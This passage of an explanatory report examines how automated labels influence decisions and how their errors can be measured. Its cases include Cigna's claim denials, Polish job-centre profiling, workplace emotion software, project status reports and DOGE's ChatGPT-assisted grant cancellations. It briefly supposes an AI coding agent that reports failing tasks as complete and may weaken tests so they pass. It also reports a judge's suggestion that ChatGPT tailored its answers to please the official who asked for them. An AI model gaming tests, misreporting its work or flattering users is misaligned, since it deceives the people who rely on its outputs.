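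The times come from company documents, but the claim that nobody opened the files comes from former staff. At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, a doctor would spend one minute on a batch of 50. That is enough time to glance at every line, or to read one claim and sign the other 49, but not to open 50 patient files.

Cigna first called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, Cigna says that it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost procedures, that the system automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that the resulting denials are less than 1% of all claims. Becker's reports, in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, that Cigna says a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at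 a time. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". Whether it is one matters little here, because people can stop checking labels produced by even a simple matching rule.

Both sides' figures could be true. If 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims that PxDx checked, it checked about five million in two months and paid most of them at once. But the 94% covers claims that the software approved by itself, not claims that a doctor looked at and decided to pay after the software found a mismatch. The number of those claims would give the override rate, but neither ProPublica nor Cigna reports it.

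They also disagree about what a doctor has to inspect. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides of the lawsuit filed, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. The software has already compared most of this information. A doctor who looks at it again could notice a faulty match, but couldn't learn that a patient's history justified the test if that history is only in the patient's file.

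The PxDx label could cause claims that nobody read to be refused instead of paid, so it did not necessarily replace inspection. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. A company presentation described the practice at the time as "Pay for all conditions without review". Cigna expected the change to produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor reading the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so inspecting such claims had never been worthwhile for the company.

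Policyholders sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), the judge allowed claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition to proceed, given Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. He dismissed the plaintiffs' main claim because, according to Cigna's summary of the ruling, nothing in their health plans required coverage or prohibited a system like PxDx. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, two named plaintiffs remained, and the trial was set for November 2027, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October to approve a class of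 3 million members. The court has therefore not yet decided how Cigna's doctors reviewed the claims.

### What appeals can reveal

Appeal records can miss wrong denials, because the second reviewer may repeat the first one's mistake. One of the PxDx denials concerned a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. He then took the case to an independent reviewer, who found seven months after the test that it had been medically necessary. If he had given up after the first appeal, Cigna's records would have shown the denial as confirmed.

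Most people never appeal a denied health insurance claim. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. According to PBS News Hour, US health insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2% of them.

Let $a$ be the share of denials that patients appeal and $r$ the share of those appeals that succeed. Even if every appeal reaches the right answer, the share of all denials that are wrong can lie anywhere between

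$$ar \quad \text{and} \quad ar + (1-a),$$

because the denials that nobody appealed might all be right or all be wrong. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* gives figures for Medicare Advantage, the private plans within the US public insurance programme for older people. In 2023, these plans denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. With a success rate of 80%, the error rate could be anything from about 10% to about 98%.

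The newsletter also describes a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how many days of care a patient should need after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The lawsuit's widely quoted "90% error rate" is the first of these figures, so it covers only appealed denials. Because so few patients appealed, the error rate across all denials could be almost anything. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the error rate is likely to be lower among denials that weren't appealed, but illness or a small bill can also stop someone with a strong case from appealing.

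An appeal can succeed even if the first decision was right on the evidence then available. Cigna says its doctors reverse denials when new information shows that the treatment was necessary. It also says the patient's doctor can resubmit the bill with a different diagnosis code and have it paid automatically. A resubmitted bill may appear in the log as neither an override nor a successful appeal. Appeals also can't be used to find wrong approvals, because people appeal only denials.

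A target can make the log of overrides useless too. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal documents show that naviHealth, which built nH Predict, set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the number of days the tool projected, and staff who missed the target risked discipline. A close match between their decisions and the projections would show that they had met the target, but not whether they agreed with the tool.

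### Poland's employment profiles

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles according to their "employment potential". The software calculated the profile from 24 items. Eight were already in the job centre's records, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview. About one in three unemployed people got the third profile, which excluded them from most of the help on offer. The software's role was officially only advisory, because the counsellor could change the profile.

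Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2018), in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, report that counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had used the option at least once, so about half knew how. Assuming counsellors rejected no correct profiles, fewer than 1% of profiles were wrong if they caught 80% of the wrong ones, and 29% were wrong if they caught only 2%.

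To change a profile rather than accept it, the counsellor had to type a justification, and she saw a message on the screen, highlighted in green, that the system recorded all changes. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, staff mostly lacked the time to consider the result in detail, but they also feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. That fear fits McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which a reviewer follows a label because a failed override is worse for her than an ordinary mistake. But lack of time would also produce few overrides, so we can't tell the two explanations apart from the 0.58% override rate.

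The UK Home Office's IPIC tool recommends immigration cases for officials to act on, and rejecting a recommendation reportedly takes more work than accepting it. A low rejection rate could therefore mean that the recommendations are good, that officials are busy, or that they would rather not explain a rejection.

The Polish interviews were also short, averaging 5.2 minutes in December 2014. In 2015, 69% of them took four minutes at most, which leaves no more than 15 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska conclude that counsellors probably never asked some of the questions directly. A guessed answer looks the same in the record as one the unemployed person gave, so an auditor would find a complete questionnaire. The unemployed person couldn't correct it either, because the ministry had advised counsellors not to show the form.

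The override rate greatly understates counsellors' influence on the result. When they asked what made it difficult to find work, they had to choose from 22 reasons, which did not include homelessness. One counsellor entered "too much competition" if she thought the person's only problem was having no address. Others made sure homeless people were put in the third profile whatever their score. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) describes three ways clerks used the software: some let it decide, some treated it as one part of a broader diagnosis, and some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected.

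A counsellor who has a profile in mind can choose the answers that produce it, and the log will contain no override even though she made the decision herself. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, and that they worked around it without openly correcting it. The 0.58% figure therefore counts only open disagreement. We can't tell from it how often the software changed counsellors' decisions or how often counsellors chose answers to change its result.

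The low rate does not mean that the profiles were good. *Are the Algorithms Misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the data on unemployed people were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied the statistical model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions. In an official evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled against profiling in 2018, on procedural grounds according to *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025), and the government then decided to abolish it.

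None of this gives an error rate, and it is hard to see how anyone could calculate one, because nobody can observe a person's "employment potential". An auditor could check whether people with the third profile found work less often than others, but people with that profile also got less help, so the label may have contributed to the outcome it predicted. An "at risk" label on a deal has the same problem. If the manager withdraws the specialist and the customer leaves, the prediction will look correct in the sales records, even if the specialist would have saved the deal.

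Status fields usually leave a poorer record than the Polish system did. A counsellor had to accept or change the profile, but a manager who sees "at risk" can continue without responding, which leaves no override to count. The Polish workaround is easy to repeat with status fields. If a project tool shows red when the expected finish slips by thirty days, a project manager who disagrees can enter an earlier date, and the log will show an ordinary update followed by a green label. Customers usually don't appeal sentiment labels either, because they seldom know that a field describes them as "negative".

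### Completion reports in software

Software teams can audit some labels more directly, because they can rerun the tests on the code. Suppose an AI coding agent marks 200 tasks as complete, but when the team reruns the tests, those for 30 tasks fail. Then at least 15% of the completion labels were wrong. The true share may be higher, because tests cover only the faults that somebody thought of, and an agent with permission to edit the tests may have made them easier to pass. A sales manager cannot check the label on a customer call this way, because she cannot repeat the call.

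Teams also keep reviewers' comments on each proposed code change, and these may show whether an automated check has affected how carefully people review. For example, a team might introduce a check that puts a green tick beside code without formatting errors, and then find that the average number of comments per change falls from five to three. If the missing comments were about formatting, the check has taken over a dull part of the work, and people may be reading the rest as carefully as before. If comments about the program's logic have also become rarer, reviewers may be treating the tick as approval of the whole change.

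The team therefore has to sort the comments by subject before drawing conclusions from their number. Even a fall in comments about logic could mean that programmers were submitting better code. To check this, the team would have to count the faults that users found after release and allow for those not yet found.

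## Interviews and surveys on status and sentiment fields at work

A log can record that a manager opened a call recording, but not that she later used the "negative" label beside it to criticise the worker who took the call. Researchers have to ask people about such uses or watch them at work. A few interviews can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is. People also tend to leave out what makes them look bad, so managers and workers may give different accounts of the same event.

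### How software infers a mood

Software can infer a mood from text, voice or a face. The simplest method for text counts words from lists of positive and negative terms. Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, cites Loughran and McDonald's finding that about three quarters of the words on a standard negative list are not negative in financial documents. Language models make fewer such mistakes because they use the context. Voice software analyses the sound of a recording, often together with a transcript, and face software analyses expressions in images or video.

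To measure the accuracy of software that labels emotions, developers need examples with known answers, but nobody can look up what a person felt. Developers usually ask several people to label each example and treat their shared answer as the truth, so the test measures how often the software agrees with onlookers. Asking the person concerned can give a different result. *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) cites a study in which the leading measures of emotion did not accurately match workers' own reports.

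Potteiger compared sentiment labels with customers' own ratings. The language model GPT-5.4 labelled the customer's tone in 70,450 support conversations held on an online fundraising platform between November 2025 and April 2026. Customers rated 3,911 of these conversations from 1 to 5. We can reconstruct the approximate counts from the published rates.

| | Rating of 1 to 3 | Rating of 4 or 5 | Total |
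|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Labelled negative | 107 | 261 | 368 |
| Labelled neutral or positive | 248 | 3,295 | 3,543 |
| Total | 355 | 3,556 | 3,911 |

Only 29% of the conversations labelled negative came from customers who gave a low rating. That is still about three times the overall rate of 9%, so a negative label is a reason to read the conversation. But 70% of the dissatisfied customers had a neutral or positive label, and a manager who reads only the conversations labelled negative would miss them.

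In a separate prompt, the same model estimated each customer's satisfaction from 1 to 5. Its low estimates were right 51% of the time, but they identified no more of the dissatisfied customers than the sentiment label did. Tone and estimated satisfaction did not match in 44% of conversations, mostly because customers who sounded neutral or negative seemed satisfied with the result. Potteiger works for Dimension Labs, whose platform produced the labels, and the company has an interest in showing that sentiment alone is not enough. The advantage of the satisfaction estimates also looks smaller in some figures. They separated satisfied from dissatisfied customers with 91% accuracy, the same accuracy as labelling every customer satisfied.

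For voice, a public competition in 2025 gives some idea of the difficulty. Dutta, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *ABHINAYA*, describe a system of five models that vote on which of eight emotions a podcast clip expresses. The usual measure for such a task combines precision $P$, the share of the software's "angry" labels that are right, with recall $R$, the share of angry clips that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

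The average score across the eight emotions was 44%, the best published result in the competition. On a separate set of clips, the software scored 63% for happiness, 51% for anger and 23% for contempt. Software would score about 51% for anger if half of its "angry" labels were right and it found half of the angry clips.

A call-centre product that only separates negative from positive has an easier task, and newer models may do better. But Dutta and colleagues left out clips on which the human annotators could not agree, and a call centre has to deal with every call.

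### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

An overall score can hide large differences between speakers. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) used 875 tweets from Los Angeles to test emotion software on African American Vernacular English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. For tweets with many features of the dialect, they used only judgements from African American annotators who spoke it.

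SpanEmo, a popular model for detecting emotion in text, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the General American English tweets that contained none, and in 60% of the comparable tweets in the African American dialect. GPT models also had a false-alarm rate more than twice as high on the dialect. One reason seems to be that swearing influenced the models' judgments of anger more than those of the dialect's speakers, who can tell when a swear word is friendly or merely emphatic.

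These error rates were not measured on a current call-centre product. The tweets date from 2010 to 2014, only three annotators spoke the dialect, and the language models tested were older than those now in use. But the gap is large enough that a buyer should ask for results by dialect before using the labels to compare people.

Dutta and colleagues do not break down their voice results by accent, so the 44% average does not show whether some speakers fare worse. A product that transcribes a call before judging its tone can also introduce transcription errors. Dorn and colleagues cite research that found Zoom's captions significantly less accurate for speakers of the African American dialect.

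*Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, 2023) cites a study by Rhue in which software that reads emotions from faces attributed more negative emotions to Black faces, however much the people smiled.

### A customer's mood and a worker's performance

A sentiment label on a call describes the customer at best, and a customer can be angry about things the worker did not cause. Potteiger gives the example of a customer who couldn't get a refund, wrote politely, thanked the agent and then gave the conversation the lowest rating, commenting that it was "too convoluted". A manager judging by tone would be pleased with the agent, but one judging by the rating would blame her for what may have been a fault in the refund process.

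Workers often have little control over the answers they give. In the call centre described in *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025), staff look up standardised responses and pass them on.

Suppose two workers each take 100 calls, and 10 of each worker's customers are angry. The first worker's customers speak General American English and the second's speak the African American dialect. If the software finds every angry customer and has the same false-alarm rates as SpanEmo, it marks about 33 of the first worker's calls as angry and 64 of the second's. A manager who ranks the workers by this figure would think that the second angers twice as many customers, although both had the same number of angry customers. Collecting more calls would not help, because the software would still wrongly mark more of the second worker's calls as angry.

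The comparison would be much fairer if the phone system assigned calls at random, because both workers would then get a similar mix of speakers and complaints. Even so, the manager could learn nothing about a worker from a single label and would need many calls to separate the worker's influence from chance.

Contact centres also ask questions about the worker's own conduct. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) uses 30 such questions, which supervisors routinely ask to check whether staff follow the rules. With advice from client account managers, the researchers classed 20 of the questions as subjective and 10 as objective. Questions about conduct avoid blaming the worker for the customer's mood, but supervisors may still disagree about the answers to the 20 subjective ones.

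### What workers say their managers do

In 2021, Roemmich and colleagues interviewed 15 workers in the United States. Six knew that their employer used software to infer workers' emotions. The other nine imagined that their existing monitoring, such as cameras, could do so. The software labelled workers rather than customers, so a manager could read the label directly as a judgement of an employee.

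Some employers used the labels for coaching. One customer service worker said that when the software rated her as not "perky enough" on a call, it played a whispered prompt to smile more. For one teacher, coaching was hard to separate from discipline. She said her employer analysed her voice and face during remote lessons, used the results to tell teachers that they weren't expressing themselves "the right way", and warned that it might not rehire them.

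Other accounts concern assessment. A call-centre worker described a colleague's performance review in which the employer combined emotion data from video with other information and concluded that the colleague was dissatisfied. Managers then began to doubt whether the colleague could do the job. A healthcare aide described a pregnant colleague whose employer raised concerns about her negative emotions around patients. The colleague felt forced to reveal her pregnancy, and she left after the employer eventually told her to improve or quit.

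These consequences are serious, but the last two accounts are second-hand and none of the four comes from the manager involved. The accounts do not show how much the software mattered compared with other factors, such as what patients had said, or whether the manager watched any recordings before acting.

Workers have nothing to report when a manager ignores the field, so interviews with workers probably make it seem more influential than it is. An audit manager, one of the nine participants with no known experience of such software, expected that emotion data could help justify employment decisions. This use differs from coaching or ranking because a manager may decide first and look for a supporting label afterwards.

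Researchers can better understand managers' reasons by interviewing both people who monitor and people who are monitored. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024) combines an analysis of Reddit posts with interviews of ten people, including managers who had both monitored others and been monitored themselves. Interviews with ten people from different industries and countries cannot show how many managers coach, rank or discipline workers in response to a negative label, or how many ignore it. A survey could measure this by asking a large sample of managers what they did the last time they saw such a label. Asking whether they find the field useful in general would mostly collect opinions.

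### How workers adapt

A teacher in Roemmich and colleagues' study controlled her face and lowered her voice so that the software would not detect stress or her disagreement with an automated lesson plan. Sociologists call it emotional labour when people produce or suppress feelings because their job requires it. Roemmich and colleagues found that workers also did this to keep their feelings private from their employer.

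This adaptation can make the label less accurate. A worker labelled "calm" may be calm or may have learned to sound calm. A test on podcasts cannot reveal this problem, because podcast speakers have no reason to perform for the software. If positive labels become more common, an employer could therefore conclude that wellbeing has improved when staff have only learned to hide their feelings.

The customer service worker who received the whispered prompts also found the software exhausting. Workers at one call centre complained about it to each other only in person, so that their employer would have no record. According to the University of Michigan School of Information, workers report anxiety and distraction from trying to get favourable readings from such systems, which they say reduces their performance. If they are right, software that an employer bought to improve performance could reduce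 it, but these studies did not measure performance.

Corvite and colleagues analysed written answers from 395 US adults about hypothetical uses of emotion software at work. About 32% saw no benefit for themselves. Others thought it could improve their wellbeing or reduce bias, but worried about their privacy, jobs and mental health. Some expected to adjust their behaviour, and others to refuse or quit. The sample deliberately included extra people from marginalised groups, so the 32% is not an estimate for the whole country. People may also behave differently when refusing would mean losing a real job. One call-centre worker told Roemmich and colleagues that everyone who wanted to stay had to sign a form agreeing to the monitoring.

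Corvite and colleagues argue that some of the harms would remain even if the software were more accurate. The teacher's case supports this, since a more accurate system would have exposed more of what she wanted to hide. But accuracy matters for other uses. A supervisor in a factory with dangerous machinery thought that detecting tired workers could prevent accidents, but she worried that the software would misread her own face, which people often read as stern when she was happy.

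Workers may never find out about such a mistake. *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace* (Boyd and Andalibi, 2023), a study of patents for this technology, warns that its failures can be invisible and still influence important decisions. Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional upgrade* reports that emotion tools are spreading to fast-food headsets and video meetings, and that employers may not have to tell staff about them.

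### Project status before and after automation

People distorted status labels long before software wrote them. In many companies, project managers report each project as green, amber or red. Snow and Keil (2002), in *The Challenge of Accurate Software Project Status Reporting*, model this reporting in two stages. The manager can misjudge the state of the project, and can then report a better or worse status than she believes is accurate.

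For *The Effects of Optimistic and Pessimistic Biasing on Software Project Status Reporting*, Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) surveyed project managers about how they reported project status. They found that managers biased 60% of their reports, and that optimistic bias was twice as common as pessimistic bias. Out of 100 reports, about 40 would therefore be too favourable, 20 too unfavourable and 40 honest, though an honest report can still be wrong. The managers were describing their own behaviour, so the true rate of bias may be higher.

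Automation removes this bias only if the software uses evidence that the manager cannot easily change. She can easily change a finish date that she types in herself. Test results are harder to change, although a team under pressure can still remove a difficult test.

Human judgement can affect the automated scores in Atlassian's deal forecasts because one input is the deal's stage, which salespeople update by hand. Wu is mainly concerned that late in a deal the stage almost reveals the outcome, which makes the forecasts look better than they are. But a salesperson who is optimistic about a weak deal could also inflate its score by moving it to a later stage.

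Atlassian may be able to do without the deal stage. On Wu's scale, random ranking of successful deals scores 0.185 and perfect ranking scores 1. A model that used only the timing and number of conversations scored 0.833, while a simpler model that added the stage and the language model's labels scored 0.805. Because the models differed in design too, the comparison does not show what the stage contributes. Salespeople can also influence the timing, for instance by holding an extra call.

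An automated label may make a manager's bias harder to notice. A director who knows that one manager always reports green can discount that manager's reports, but has less reason to discount a green label from software, even if the same manager typed in the dates. But a manager may find it easier to pass on bad news if she can say the system produced it.

To find out which effect is stronger, a company could randomly assign projects to human or automated reporting and have independent auditors judge their condition on the same day. The auditors should not wait for the final result, because a red label may bring help that rescues the project. The company would also have to record what executives do with the reports, because more accurate labels would not stop executives from ignoring bad news. In *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, Keil and colleagues (2014) warn that this happens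 often.

### Scores that staff work around

Managers can also overestimate how much their staff use a score. For *Algorithms in Practice*, Christin (2017) observed people in web newsrooms and US criminal courts. In both places, staff used the software differently from how its supporters intended. They delayed using it, manipulated it or openly criticised it. An organisation that asked only the people who bought the software would have missed this.

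For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) interviewed and observed workers who used a predictive tool at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County. How much the workers relied on the tool's score depended partly on what they knew about a family that was missing from the tool's data, and partly on pressure from the organisation. The workers also noticed that the tool predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home within two years, while they were often trying to decide whether the child was safe now.

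This changes how to interpret some of the overrides in the hotline's records. A worker who investigates a family with a low score may accept that removal is unlikely over two years and still worry about tonight. A support manager may ignore a "negative" label because she wants to know whether the customer got a refund, which the label doesn't show.

Interviews, unlike experiments, rely on people's own accounts of how a label affects them. People may like to describe themselves as independent, and someone who sincerely says she ignores a label may still follow it more often than she realises. Researchers can check these accounts by asking managers for their reasons and also varying whether they see the label.

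Atlassian had not studied how its labels affect decisions when Wu's 2026 paper appeared. Wu points out that the system writes about the work of identifiable employees, so its labels can become part of performance management even if nobody planned this. A label for why a deal failed may imply that the salesperson was at fault, and Wu recommends checking whether any reasons on the list of possible labels imply such judgements.

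In a test on 33 deals, 77% of the reasons that the recommended version returned were correct. The test left out deals where nobody could determine the reason, so the labels may be less reliable in everyday use. A manager who treats each label as a finding about a salesperson could blame many people unfairly.

### The EU ban on inferring emotions at work

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, which come from physical or behavioural characteristics such as a person's face, voice or typing rhythm.

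What a person writes is not biometric data in this sense, so the ban generally doesn't cover software that looks for frustration in the wording of an employee's emails, though it does cover software that infers frustration from her voice. A product that transcribes her calls and analyses only the words is probably outside the ban too, but it would be banned if it also used her tone of voice to infer her emotions. Other duties in the AI Act and data protection law can still apply to text.

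The Commission also says the ban stops a call centre from using webcams or voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but not its customers' anger. The ban therefore does not clearly prevent a manager from judging a worker by her customers' sentiment labels, although these labels are a poor measure of her performance.

One reason for the ban is doubt about whether software can infer emotions reliably, especially because people express them differently across cultures. But Dorn and colleagues found a similar problem in text. The distinction also differs from the one some workers make. A social worker told Roemmich and colleagues that she objected to an employer analysing how she wrote as well as how her body reacted, but was willing to answer questions about her feelings because she could choose what to reveal.

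The ban does not cover every use that workers described. The Act does not count fatigue as an emotion, so the factory supervisor's employer could use software to detect tired workers without breaking this rule. The Commission also allows emotion recognition for personal training if the results are not shared with the personnel department and cannot affect the worker's assessment or promotion. The American teacher's employer could not have used this exception in Europe because it included the results in her performance metrics.

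## Court rulings and official inquiries into decisions with no traceable source

Court cases and official inquiries can show in detail how a label led to a decision that nobody could properly explain. Researchers who interview managers rely on what the managers choose to tell them, whereas a court can order an organisation to hand over its emails and spreadsheets, and lawyers can question the people involved under oath. Cases and inquiries can't show how often this happens, because they begin with decisions that somebody noticed and had the means to challenge. The least traceable decisions are probably also the least likely to reach a court, because the people affected may never suspect that a label existed if the organisation kept no trace of it.

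### Three sets of labels for the humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities is a US federal agency that pays for research, books, archives and museum projects. In early April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven grant holders sued. McMahon (2026), a federal judge in New York, ruled in their favour on 7 May 2026. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* draws on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

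In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end federal spending on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and what he called "gender ideology". The agency's own staff then reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one "high", "medium", "low" or "not applicable" for its connection with these subjects. They did not cancel any grants as part of this review.

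On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Trump had created, met the agency's leaders. Both were in their twenties. Neither had assessed humanities projects or worked in government before joining DOGE. Both had backgrounds in technology, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*.

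Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for a list of words he called "Detection Codes", which included "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "citizenship", "melting pot" and "gay". He sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", and later admitted that these labels reflected his and Cavanaugh's subjective views. One of the "craziest" grants was for a virtual-reality project about Indigenous culture at Mesa Verde National Park.

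Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel, so he then turned to those that the agency's staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each description from the staff's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No" and add an explanation, in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term.

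The question was likely to produce a "Yes" because "at all" sets a very low threshold and the required format did not allow ChatGPT to abstain. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a project to digitise radio broadcasts of Boston Pops concerts, on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promotes diversity. It also answered "Yes" for an edition of ancient Roman laws, on the grounds that the edition would contribute to understanding Roman history and law. For a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, the explanation only summarised the project and ended with "#DEI".

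McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. This is possible, but she cites no test of it. Giving the same model the same descriptions with a neutral question and a definition of DEI could test it. The low threshold alone might explain the results.

The ruling gives no error rate for these labels, and calculating one would require a definition of DEI. The judge wrote that many labels had no connection with any coherent definition of the term, but she did not count them. She chose her examples to make that point, so they show that the process produced absurd labels but can't be used to estimate how common those labels were.

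### What the officials read

Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox read the short description of each project in the spreadsheet and checked the size of the grant and whether any money remained. When a lawyer asked whether they had reviewed the applications, he answered, "We did not." They also did not look at project websites or the agency's earlier assessments. He considered the spreadsheet descriptions thorough.

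The agency normally sends an application to a panel of experts, then to staff, then to a council of private citizens appointed by the President, and finally to the chair. Each cancelled grant had therefore been through several rounds of review, and its file contained much more than would fit in a spreadsheet cell. Fox and Cavanaugh did not meaningfully inspect the underlying evidence, but they had a summary of it as well as the label.

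That summary was enough to expose some of the mistakes, such as linking an application for Boston Pops recordings to DEI. But the judge found no evidence that either man had seriously checked whether ChatGPT's reasons made sense. Fox called its answers an "intermediary step", yet neither he nor the government could name a grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. Cigna's records left some doubt about what its doctors did with each denied claim, but in this case the reviewers testified to what they had not read.

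We can't infer from the number of labelled grants how many cancellations the labels caused. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists for cancellation and spared only about 40 grants from the Biden years. Officials had labelled 1,057 of the cancelled grants as DEI, and the other 420 or so had no such label. On these figures, a grant without the label still had roughly a 91% chance of cancellation.

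Cavanaugh confirmed that a grant labelled DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep. McMahon concludes that DOGE cancelled the 1,057 grants because of the label alone. This fits the evidence about the officials' reasons, but the figures suggest that DOGE would have cancelled most of the grants even without the label, because the previous administration had awarded them. If so, the label may have served mainly as a justification.

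The label "DEI: yes" differs from a typical status field because DOGE had a rule that tied it to an action, so it worked as a recommendation, and the people who applied it were looking for reasons to cancel. A sales manager who sees "at risk" usually has no such rule and would prefer to keep the customer. The case is therefore better evidence of how labels are passed through an organisation than of how strongly an ordinary label influences a neutral reader.

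### The chairman's signature

The power to award these grants legally belongs to the agency's chair. Michael McDonald, the acting chairman, received the final lists from Fox. The lists combined the staff's ratings with ChatGPT's answers, and each grant had a "Yes" or "No" and a short "DEI Rationale". Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written many of the rationales. He later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel.

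McDonald noticed that some of the rationales were poor. On 1 April, he told Fox by email that there was no justification for cancelling a project whose rationale made clear it had no DEI component. In the same email he wrote, "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation.

When lawyers later showed McDonald individual entries, he disagreed with several. One was for a plan to digitise African-American newspapers from California, which ChatGPT had labelled as DEI for "preserving and sharing underrepresented voices". Another was for digitising old medical books with paper flaps that readers can lift. The stated rationale was that this would promote inclusivity, which McDonald said mischaracterised the grant.

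DOGE sent the cancellation letters from an email account outside the agency and typed McDonald's signature at the bottom. In one evening, it delivered 1,208 of the 1,220 letters addressed to organisations. The version that the ruling reproduces cites the agency's priorities, the President's agenda and a failure to comply with the terms of the grant, although DOGE had not examined whether any recipient had broken those terms. It does not mention DEI or ChatGPT, so scholars who received it saw no label that they could dispute. The contact address on the letter was McDonald's.

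The signature has continued to mislead readers. WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) states that McDonald sent the letters, although the ruling it reports on found that DOGE had sent them.

McDonald also testified that he had been "the final decider". The judge did not believe him, partly because McDonald could not explain how DOGE had chosen which grants to keep. He did not know, for instance, why a grant for 200 encyclopedia entries on the Revolutionary era in Virginia had survived. This alone would be weak evidence against his claim, since someone who approves a list without reading it has still made a decision. The stronger evidence is that McDonald asked Fox and Cavanaugh to spare some grants and they refused.

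### The argument that ChatGPT had done it

The plaintiffs argued that the government had punished grant holders for their viewpoints. The government replied in part that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's, not its own. It said Fox had used the tool only to bring out the context in the descriptions and to inform the rationales.

McMahon rejected this argument because people had made every choice that mattered. DOGE chose the tool, wrote the question, decided that any connection with DEI would count against a grant, and then adopted the answers. ChatGPT was, in her words, "the Government's chosen instrument". She compared the argument to a lawyer's attempt to blame AI for invented case citations in a filing, an excuse that courts do not accept.

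Fox's testimony also undermined the argument, because he agreed with labels that the government tried to attribute to ChatGPT. He defended the DEI label on a documentary about Jewish women whom the Nazis used as slave labour, saying it focused on Jewish culture and women's voices. He also agreed that a film about the Colfax Massacre, a mass killing of Black Americans after the Civil War, was DEI because it was "focused on a singular race".

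Her reasoning would be harder to apply to a label in a purchased product. DOGE wrote its own question, whereas a sales manager usually has no say in how a vendor's software defines "at risk" and may not be able to find out the definition. The manager still chooses to act on the label, but the vendor and whoever in the firm selected and configured the software chose the criterion.

### What the ruling does and does not require

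The ruling has three grounds, and none of them is a general duty to read the evidence before acting on a label.

- The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, prevents the government from withdrawing support for private expression because it dislikes the viewpoint. The judge treated DEI as a viewpoint. It therefore did not matter whether a label was correct, because cancelling a grant for a viewpoint that officials wrongly thought it expressed is also unlawful.
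- The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection restricts official decisions based on characteristics such as race, religion and sex. Fox's keyword list was central to this finding because its terms named such groups openly, and he confirmed that he had run it through every description. Many of ChatGPT's rationales also gave a group as the only reason, for example that a project concerned a Black community.
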